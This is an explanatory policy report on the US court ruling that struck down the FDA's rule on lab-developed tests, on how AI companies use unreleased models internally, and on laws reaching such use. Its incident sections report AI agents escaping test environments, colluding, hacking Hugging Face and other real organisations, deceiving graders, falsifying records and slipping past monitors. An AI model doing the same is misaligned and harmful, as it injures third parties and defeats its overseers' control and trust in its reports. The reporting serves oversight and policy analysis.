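The court defined LDTs as tests that professionals develop, validate and perform "within a single clinical laboratory". Papagiannopoulos notes that the court did not explain whether its reasoning would also cover tests that do not meet that condition. In theory, the FDA could still claim authority over a test that one company designs and several laboratories run. But the court's main argument was that performing a test is a service, and this is just as true when several laboratories perform it.

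Software is another uncertain case. The laboratories had argued that only tangible products can be devices. The FDA disagreed but told the judge that the question did not need settling, because the rule concerned physical test systems. The court still read "device" to mean physical things. Someone opposed to the FDA regulating diagnostic software could cite that reading, even though the case was not about software. Papagiannopoulos expects the same reasoning to come up in disputes over artificial intelligence in medical care.

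### No appeal

The FDA had asked the judge to limit any relief to the organisations that sued. The judge refused because working out which laboratories belonged to which association would have been impractical, and because Fifth Circuit precedent makes cancelling an unlawful rule for everyone the normal remedy. Sending the rule back to the agency would have been pointless, because no better explanation could give the FDA a power that Congress had withheld. ACLA said in its announcement, *Federal Court Vacates FDA Rule on Laboratory Developed Testing Services*, that the court had accepted many of its main arguments.

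The ruling came about five weeks before the first stage of the FDA's plan was due to begin, and the government did not appeal. On 19 September 2025, the FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* formally restored the old wording of the regulation by removing the ten words the agency had added. AABB, which represents blood banks and transfusion services and had opposed the rule, welcomed its end in *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025).

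The decision not to appeal is weak evidence of how strong the FDA's legal case was. The Biden administration's lawyers wrote the agency's briefs, the last of them in December 2024, but the Trump administration was in office by the time the court ruled. The health department's lawyers had already changed their position on LDTs after the previous change of president.

No appeals court has ruled on whether the FDA has authority over these tests, and one district judge's opinion does not bind other courts. A future administration could in principle claim that authority again and hope another judge would rule differently. Papagiannopoulos thinks this would be very hard without a new law, because the court rejected the FDA's basic claim to authority, not just the way the agency had written the rule.

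### What the FDA still controls

The FDA still regulates test kits and much of what a laboratory uses to build its own tests. Arnold & Porter says the agency still claims authority over components, kits and some software. The FDA can therefore act against a supplier that sells a faulty reagent, even if it cannot act against the laboratory that uses it.

The FDA can also use its policies on products sold "for research use only". Suppliers may not promote these products for diagnosing patients, and the agency has taken action against some that did. Laboratories often use such products in LDTs, so strict enforcement could indirectly affect many tests. But the guidance is narrow and not binding, and it was written before algorithms became essential to complex tests.

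The FDA regulates software as a device when its purpose is to analyse or interpret medical information for clinical use. The law firm Arnold & Porter therefore warns laboratories that the agency may claim power over the algorithm in a test, even if it cannot regulate the rest of the test. A laboratory would have an obvious defence, because the court focused on physical objects. The firm expects the FDA to enforce its remaining powers only in a few cases, such as tests that could lead doctors to miss a life-threatening disease, partly because the agency may not want another lawsuit.

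The ruling may also have weakened the FDA's authority in areas where it had never exempted laboratories, such as the emergency authorisation it required for Covid-19 tests. The FDA could require this only if the tests were devices. The Texas case was not about emergencies, but if a laboratory's test is a service in an ordinary year, it is hard to see why it would be a device in a pandemic.

### Who would check a new test today

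No single body has taken over from the FDA. Several have some power over LDTs, but they act at different times and look for different things:

| Body | What it can do | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | Regulate kits, components and some software that laboratories buy | Mostly before the supplier sells them |
| CMS | Certify and inspect the laboratory | Before it opens, then about every two years |
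| New York | Approve or reject the test for patients in the state | Before use, except for low-risk tests |
| Private accreditors | Require clinical validation, in some cases | At inspections |
| Insurers | Refuse to pay for a test without good evidence | When the laboratory seeks payment |
| Federal Trade Commission | Act against misleading claims | After the laboratory makes them |
| Private litigants | Sue the laboratory | After something goes wrong |

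Suppose a laboratory built the blood-protein test today and offered it only to patients outside New York. If it bought the antibody from a supplier, the FDA's rules would apply to that purchase. CMS inspectors would eventually check whether the laboratory had shown that it could measure the protein. But no federal body would ask whether the cut-off makes sense, or whether 4 percent or 31 percent of the positive results are right. An insurer might ask, but only about tests it pays for.

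The main gap the ruling left is in the oversight of clinical validity, and for most LDTs that gap already existed. The 2024 rule would have closed it only gradually, and mostly for new tests. The court held that the FDA could not close it under current law, but did not claim that CLIA does. That leaves the job to Congress or, possibly, to CMS.

### A new bill

On 19 May 2026, Representative Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, introduced the Enhancing Clinical Laboratory Innovation and Access Act. The bill would state in law that LDTs are not medical devices and put them under an expanded version of CLIA, run by CMS. According to Arnold & Porter, it would keep or strengthen requirements for test validity, transparency and oversight after a test is in use.

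This makes Dunn's bill a compromise between the VITAL and VALID Acts, the failed bills described earlier. It would follow the laboratories' view on who should regulate them and part of the FDA's view on what needs regulating.

The bill seems unlikely to pass, because Congress has been unable to agree on LDTs since at least 2007. In the summer of 2026, Arnold & Porter advised readers to watch for more sponsors, a committee hearing and a matching Senate bill, and warned that time was running out before the November elections. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and a member will have to reintroduce it.

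The laboratories are also under less pressure to make a deal than they were in 2024. While the FDA's rule was in force, a law moving LDTs to CMS would have spared them premarket review. Now that the court has struck down the rule, as they wanted, Dunn's bill would add to the requirements they face.

### CMS asks for advice

CMS can change its CLIA regulations without an act of Congress. In mid-July 2026, it published a request for information with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, asking what to update. Such requests change no rules, but agencies often use them to prepare proposals. ASHE's *CMS releases RFI on clinical laboratory regulations* lists topics ranging from breath testing to cybersecurity and emergency preparedness. According to Epstein Becker Green's *CMS Seeks Broad Stakeholder Input on CLIA Regulations*, the agency also asked how laboratories should validate tests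 that the FDA has not cleared or approved. The comment period closed on 14 September.

The Association for Molecular Pathology, one of the groups that won in Texas, asked in its comments for an explicit clinical validity requirement. ADLM (2026) asked CMS to hold artificial intelligence tools to the same standards of expertise, validation and monitoring as traditional laboratory testing. Those standards would cover some software over which the FDA's authority is now uncertain, but only when a laboratory uses it.

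A clinical validity requirement from CMS could face its own legal trouble. The CLIA statute calls for "valid and reliable" laboratory examinations, and CMS has long taken "valid" to mean analytically valid. The government relied on that reading in Texas when it argued that CLIA left a gap for the FDA to fill, while the Association for Molecular Pathology argued that CLIA's wording already covers clinical validity. If CMS now adopted the association's view, it would have to abandon its own interpretation, and after *Loper Bright* a court would not have to defer to the new one. But the laboratory groups most likely to sue might find it awkward to challenge a reading that one of them had argued for in court.

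CMS would also need people who can judge clinical evidence, an expertise it has lacked so far. It could hire reviewers, or rely on New York's programme or on private organisations, which Arnold & Porter says policymakers are increasingly considering. A cheaper option would be to require laboratories to keep clinical evidence on file and have inspectors check only that it exists. That would be a modest improvement, since inspectors could identify laboratories with no evidence.

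CMS may instead loosen its rules. Two days before the comment period closed, the pathologist Sundling (2026), in *Urgent action needed for safe laboratory testing*, relayed a warning from the American Society for Clinical Pathology, which expected CMS to follow the request with a proposal to do so. CLIA is the only federal system that still applies to the whole of an LDT, so looser rules would matter more now than before the court's decision.

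## How are unreleased AI models used inside companies, and what has gone wrong?

Government inspectors visit the laboratories that make LDTs, but most of what outsiders know about AI models inside companies comes from the companies themselves or from a few researchers they invited in. These accounts show that AI now does much of the companies' own work. They also describe several break-ins at outside organisations in 2026, all during tests of the models' abilities.

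### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed figures. It reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the code contributed at the company in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line. For comparison, Stix and colleagues cite a 2024 report that Google was generating more than a quarter of its new code with AI.

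The share of research done by AI is harder to measure. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to look productive, though a company that misleads investors in a securities filing risks legal trouble.

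A 45-fold increase in code does not imply an equal increase in research. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, noted in a personal post that if other kinds of work are a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only so far. If engineers used to spend half their time on work that has to grow in step with the code, even instant coding would let them produce only twice as much code. A 45-fold rise therefore suggests that the other work sped up too, or that much of the new code matters less than the old. One reader of the post described the second case, in which a team can test product ideas more quickly but finds good ones about as often as before.

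The best outside evidence on research speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. On the simplest reading, progress without that help would be about 1.2 times its earlier pace.

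The estimate is rough. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Tasks with clear answers may also be easier to speed up than the rest of research. Readers can't settle these doubts because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers.

### A threshold that the company measures itself

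Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets it if progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in the private version, which METR read. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

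In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

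The difference between 1.97 and 2 hardly matters as a measure of danger. But Anthropic gave the public a firmer answer in August than it had given METR, and outsiders know this only because the company let METR read the private version.

### How internal use differs from public use

Internal systems have fewer safeguards and wider access than public ones. They also differ in who controls them and how often they change, as Kwon and Casper describe.

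Customers use a model through a fixed interface that limits and logs what they do. Employees can sometimes rewrite the model's standing instructions, connect new tools or let one AI system call on others. An employee could direct such a system toward a harmful goal on purpose, or by accident through badly written instructions. Several systems working together may also behave in ways that none of them does alone.

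Customers also want a product to stay the same long enough to build on it, so a company tends to release distinct versions. But it can retrain, copy and reconnect an internal system at any time, which makes it hard to decide when to review the system or what exactly to examine. An internal system also lacks the outside users, researchers, journalists and competitors who might notice a fault in a public product, leaving only the company's staff to notice one.

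Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI monitored a large majority of its internal coding agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks on their own using software tools. Anthropic also reviewed records of its internal coding agents and put automatic controls on the most autonomous ones. The gap between internal and public safeguards is therefore uneven, and at both companies it was widest in testing.

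### Why a company might keep its best model

Stix and colleagues expected companies to hold back their most capable models increasingly often. AI researchers are among the scarcest and most expensive workers, so a company with a model that can do their job can save on labour and build its next model sooner. It can then use that model to build another and pull further ahead of competitors. Selling the model would give competitors the same help. Kwon and Casper add that some uses may be too risky to offer outside the company.

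Companies also have strong reasons to sell their models, since customers' payments help cover the cost of computing. So far, the leading companies have kept releasing very capable models, and a lasting retreat from the public market is only a forecast. But some models are unavailable to anyone outside the company. OpenAI trained several research models in the spring of 2026 with no plan to release them, and Anthropic had an internal model about as capable as its powerful Claude Mythos 5. Both companies' internal models were involved in that year's incidents.

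### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious incident happened in July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) traced the problem back to training runs in May and June. OpenAI had kept the agents offline and apart from one another in many of these runs, but on 12 May an agent left a note for others on a shared internal service, and on 26 May one reached the internet. An internal team noticed such behaviour in late May. The leaders who handled a security problem with the same service in early July did not understand how significant the agents' messages were. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*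 (2026) identified several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which they had to break into software and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents contacted one another from 8 July onwards and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

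Many of these agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. The agents soon found a shortcut to the right answers, but their messages show that they expected the grader to check how they had obtained them, so they looked for ways to fool it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how answers were obtained, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

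Over the weekend of 11 and 12 July, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They obtained a limited amount of private data and the credentials for several internal systems, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign that the intruder had altered public models or datasets. The company still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire outside investigators, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement. In an update, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services, two of them only to read. By 19 July, the agents had also gained full administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

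Some agents refused to take part. One wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical" and left, and others tried to stop the transfer of private data.

OpenAI had deliberately run the test with fewer safeguards than its products have, to measure the most the models could do. It later found that adding ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. OpenAI also had a system that checks agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not using it on these tests. The company calculated that the August version of that system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

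When Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The staff had to use a model with downloadable weights, running on their own machines.

### What the outside investigators could see

Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand complete records of agents' actions and reasoning, which is unusually open for an AI company. In July OpenAI had said publicly that the models were trying to get the test's solutions. With this access, the investigators showed that most of the models' effort went into deceiving the grader.

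OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the incidents in training and most of the attack on the company's own systems. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's handling of the warnings either, so the public has only the company's account of it. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the investigators reported that it had removed nothing important beyond what they noted. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits.

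The three investigators had more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. About 7 percent of the records they evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents under investigation. The investigators also acknowledged that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders, and that this influenced some of their decisions in drafting the report, though they stood by its conclusions. Inspectors with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about whether companies would invite them back.

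### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environments. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environments had internet access, although the models had been told there was none.

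In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. It continued after identifying the target as real in its written reasoning. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry, where 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into that company's systems. In the last case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

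In August, Anthropic found a fourth case. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, but the first search had missed the records of it. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious. This is reassuring, but Anthropic designed and ran the search itself, and used Claude to review the records that an initial scan had flagged.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it thought the incidents were closer to an operational mistake than to a fault in the models, because the models appeared to believe that the real internet was part of the exercise. After more experiments, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written. When Anthropic recreated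 one scenario, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models about 30 percent. Those models always correctly described the recreated environment as simulated, so the rates may not carry over to real systems.

Monitoring would not have caught everything either. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reviews records after the fact, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. A separate monitor that blocks actions as they happen caught this behaviour.

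On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions online during a hacking test run by the institute. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access in the test.

### Testing or use, and how outsiders found out

All of the disclosed break-ins happened during testing, though the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack first appeared in training:

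| Event (2026) | What the models were doing | Who outside was affected | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, July | OpenAI's own hacking test | Hugging Face and four accounts on other services | Hugging Face announced a break-in; OpenAI identified its agents as the cause five days later |
| Three Claude models, from April | Hacking tests built by an outside partner | Three organisations, and systems that ran the malicious software | Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure |
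| Early Claude Opus 4.6, January | Hacking test built by the same partner | Other outside systems | Anthropic found the records while collecting material for METR |
| Claude Mythos 5, reported in August | UK AI Security Institute's hacking test | Systems on the live internet | The institute reported it |

None of these models was writing code for staff, running servers or doing other routine work when it caused harm, so a rule that covered only everyday use would have missed all of this harm. But the record does not show that everyday use is safe. It may be safer because companies monitor it more closely and give the models less reason to attack anything, or it may have caused incidents that nobody has found. In October, METR reported gaps in the system that OpenAI had used to monitor its internal agents, including ways for an agent to avoid it.

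Detection depended heavily on luck and on the victims. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion on its own and published a notice on 16 July, without knowing whose AI was responsible. Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI. On 20 July, OpenAI asked for help cancelling Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI's investigators had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same attack.

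Anthropic tried to contact the three affected organisations on 27 July but could reach only two, and neither had detected the intrusion. As with wrong test results, the people harmed were badly placed to report the problem. OpenAI might still have found its problem through its own alert on 19 July without Hugging Face's notice. But Anthropic searched its records only because OpenAI had gone public, and it found the January case only because METR was going to investigate the others.

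Outside pressure also affected how much the companies disclosed. Fortune (2026) reported in July that AI executives were demanding more detail about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI promised a full technical report and published it a month later. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) noted that OpenAI had disclosed another case the day before, in which it paused a pre-release model that had left its isolated environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site.

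### Pauses, containment and safety cases

In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. It also took the July research model out of use and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Anthropic paused hacking tests and stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. By the end of August it had restarted most of that training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

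Leaders of both companies had recently signed a letter calling for a way to slow frontier development if necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry attributed the pauses to the letter. One commentator, widely thought to be an OpenAI researcher, hoped the companies would act before an incident next time.

On 26 August, OpenAI said it would isolate risky work more strictly and monitor the reasoning of every capable model during tests and during training that involved tools. Staff who received a severe alert would have 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm, and should stop the work if they could not. Less than a month later, a research model gained limited internet access anyway, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

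In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that frontier training now runs with no live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. A central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. A model must now pass a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

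The review before staff use is the closest OpenAI has come to premarket review of an internal tool. But OpenAI set this requirement itself and can change it, much as the FDA could change its enforcement policy on LDTs.

Anthropic's experience suggests why companies had left testing exposed. In spring 2026, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, partly because it was using many more autonomous agents internally. The company admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. It has since introduced a monitor that blocks attempts to leave a test environment, and has asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to follow certain precautions. These include first checking that each task can be solved, since models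 facing an impossible task are more likely to look for a way around it.

### Loss of control

Writing in 2025, before any of these incidents, Stix and colleagues concentrated on two harms that internal deployment might cause. One is loss of control, which they thought could happen if a company unknowingly used a "scheming" model for AI research. A scheming model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. If it does useful work, the company gives it more access and computing power. It might then influence how the company builds later models, or undermine the safety research that could expose it, until people can no longer reliably correct or stop the systems.

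Parts of this have now happened. OpenAI's agents got around their containment and cooperated without permission. They also gained administrator control over some of OpenAI's computers and falsified small parts of their own records. Some agents stopped working on their assigned tasks and gathered access and credentials that might be useful to the group.

Nobody has observed a hidden long-term goal in these incidents. The agents at OpenAI were trying to pass a test, and Anthropic found no sign that its models had pursued anything beyond their task or tried to evade oversight. The attacks also ended, though in Hugging Face's case partly because the company fought back. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and suggested, as a personal forecast, that it might be the last one. A better-supported worry is that Anthropic's checks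 before release did not reveal how far its models would go, so a company could use a similar model for its own research without knowing this about it.

### Hidden concentration of power

The other harm could occur even if the models obey their instructions. If AI took over most AI research at one company, and each generation of models built a better one more quickly, the company could gain an enormous economic and strategic advantage before governments or the public knew that the models existed. Stix and colleagues feared that this could weaken democratic institutions, gradually or suddenly, because nobody outside the company could limit how it used its lead.

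So far, there is evidence only for the first step. AI appears to be speeding up research at Anthropic, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra calculated by simple extrapolation that if the acceleration compounds, it would lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. This assumes that the trend continues and that gains on well-specified tasks carry over to the rest of research. There is no public evidence that any company has used an unreleased model to gain political power.

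Ordinary commercial secrecy could still make such a lead hard to detect. Anthropic withheld METR's most informative evidence from the published report to avoid helping competitors. That is a normal reason for confidentiality, but governments that rely on the report see the same redactions as competitors.

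## Which laws already reach AI models used only in-house?

Several laws already cover AI models that a company uses only in-house. They mostly require the company to assess its own risks and report on them, and none requires a regulator's approval before staff start using a frontier model. California and New York regulate internal use explicitly. The European Union's AI Act does not mention it by name, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to it.

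Much of the disagreement is about the meaning of single words, as it was with "device" in the Texas case. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed AI laws in the US and the EU, and found that "deploy" could usually mean more than a public or commercial release. That broader reading is arguable only where a law does not define the word. California, New York and a 2025 federal bill all define it as giving access to someone outside the company.

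### Systems and models in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Frontier models are general-purpose models. Companies that provide the most advanced of these models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists cyber offence and loss of control among them. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, these companies must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules.

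The EU AI Act applies to an AI system when a company places it on the EU market or puts it into service in the EU. For a general-purpose model, Article 2(1)(a) mentions only "placing on the market". The difference matters for in-house use because "putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union", while "placing on the market" seems to mean selling.

### The argument that in-house models are covered

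*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument that the EU's AI Act can apply to models used only in-house. Suppose an AI company gives its engineers in Dublin a coding agent built on a model that nobody outside the company can use. The agent is an AI system because it combines the model with instructions, tools and permissions. The company has put that system into service because it has supplied it for its own use in the EU.

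The next step depends on Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's binding articles. Under this recital, when a company builds its own model into its own system and then puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". The duties for models would then apply too, including risk assessment and incident reporting if the model is advanced enough.

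This would cover most everyday in-house use, because staff can do little with a model that has no software around it. Kwon and Casper accept the argument for most models that a company relies on in its operations.

Pistillo also considers a more direct reading, under which internal use itself counts as placing a model on the market. The Act's definition covers supplying a model for "use on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge. The Commission's handbook on product rules describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business context, and the EU's regulation on deforestation counts goods that a trader uses in its own business. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models give a model "used for internal processes" as an example of one on the market. But Pistillo finds this reading less persuasive, because it stretches the ordinary meaning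 of "placing on the market" and leaves very little difference between that and putting a product into service.

The Act's purpose is another argument against exempting in-house general-purpose models, because an exemption would leave the Act covering in-house systems built on weak, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones.

The Act applies to foreign providers that put a system into service in the EU, to staff who use one there, and to systems abroad whose output people use in the EU. However, a US company that ran a system only in the US and kept all its output there could reasonably claim to be outside the Act.

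### The argument that they are not covered

Article 2(1)(a) of the EU AI Act mentions both "placing on the market" and "putting into service" for AI systems, but only "placing on the market" for general-purpose models. Lawmakers could have included "putting into service" for models too if they had wanted to cover those that companies use only in-house. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

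Recital 97 is a weak basis for overcoming this, because recitals are not binding. Under EU case law that Pistillo cites, a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it. Pistillo uses this rule to reject a broad reading of Recital 109 that would have widened the research exemption. A company could use the same rule against Pistillo, arguing that Recital 97 adds a trigger for models that Article 2 leaves out. Pistillo could reply that the Act never defines "supply", so the recital only clarifies a vague term.

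Recital 97 also states that the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. It adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. An AI company might put its in-house research in the exempt category, but that research produces the company's next product.

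The argument for coverage seems stronger for a frontier model that staff in the EU use every day, but it relies on several steps, and no court has ruled on any of them.

### The research exemptions

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts any model or system that a company both builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The word "sole" makes the exemption narrow, because a general model that designs experiments and also repairs customers' software has more than one purpose. Under Recital 25, any other system used for research remains subject to the Act.

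A model that a company builds only to do AI research is harder to classify. The Act contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research but defines neither. Pistillo looks for guidance in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, whereas product-oriented research includes scaling up production.

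By analogy, a small model that researchers train to behave deceptively so they can study deception safely would be exempt, as would a model built to study how neural networks work internally. A system that makes training the next commercial model more efficient would not be exempt.

Pistillo admits that the analogy has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is an enormous scientific project, and results from pure research may end up in a product anyway. The EU's data protection law also describes scientific research much more broadly, including technological development and privately funded work, and a company with an in-house AI researcher would prefer that description.

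Article 2(8) matters more for the break-ins of 2026. It exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo reads the exemption as ending when staff start using the system for their work, so it would not exempt internal deployment. But it could still exempt earlier tests, and all the known break-ins happened during tests. Even if the Act covers in-house models, it may therefore not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face.

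The exemption does not cover real-world testing, as the regulatory news service MLex (2026) points out. Lawmakers probably had planned trials in mind, such as testing a system on members of the public. It's unclear whether a test meant to be isolated becomes a real-world test if the model escapes.

The answer may also depend on which model caused the harm. The law firm Faegre Drinker says the Hugging Face attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, Article 2(8) would not exempt tests of it. But according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model that it never released. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required a report of the Hugging Face incident but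 may not require reports of future incidents.

### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out how companies can meet the Act's duties for models. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Signatories promise to assess systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", and to develop or use a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. The code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Signatories must report whether they have used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

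The code applies only to models that the Act covers, so it may not reach every in-house model. If a company intends to sell a model in the EU, its duties can apply from the start of training. The EU AI Act Newsletter relayed the view that the AI Office could therefore seek some oversight of Anthropic's Mythos if Anthropic planned to offer the model in Europe. If a company never intends to sell the model, the argument for coverage has to rely on Recital 97 or one of Pistillo's other routes.

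The code also gives regulators less information about in-house models. A company must give the AI Office a detailed Model Report only when it places a model on the market. Before that, the main document is its safety framework, which Kwon and Casper note is a high-level description of the company's processes. Signatories set their own risk levels and decide which are acceptable, so a company could treat in-house use as low-risk and needing fewer safeguards.

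### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and as amended it closely follows California's law.

Both states define "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, so a developer must publish a transparency report only when it releases a model. But both laws have provisions on internal use, mostly for large developers. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks "resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must review its risk assessments when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally". Every quarter, it must also send the state a confidential summary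 of its assessments of the risks from internal use.

Neither law defines "extensively". If 500 employees use a new model to draft emails while one automated system uses another model day and night to change the company's training code, the first model has more users but the second could do more damage. Kwon and Casper note that the laws do not specify whether to measure length of use, amount of use, connection to other systems or how much the company relies on the results. The developer can therefore decide for itself when to carry out the review. The word "extensively" does not appear in the requirement to send quarterly summaries, so that requirement should apply even if a company claims its internal use is not extensive.

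The two laws differ mainly in how quickly the state hears about problems and how it finds out which companies to watch:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Registration with the state | None | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York; renewed every two years |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Report if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
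| Protection for whistleblowers | For staff who handle the risk of such incidents | None in the Act |

In both states, the report must mention whether the incident involved internal use.

California's SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face did not physically injure anyone, so OpenAI could argue that the law did not require a report. A regulator could answer that the agents tried to deceive the grader and took over one of the company's own research clusters.

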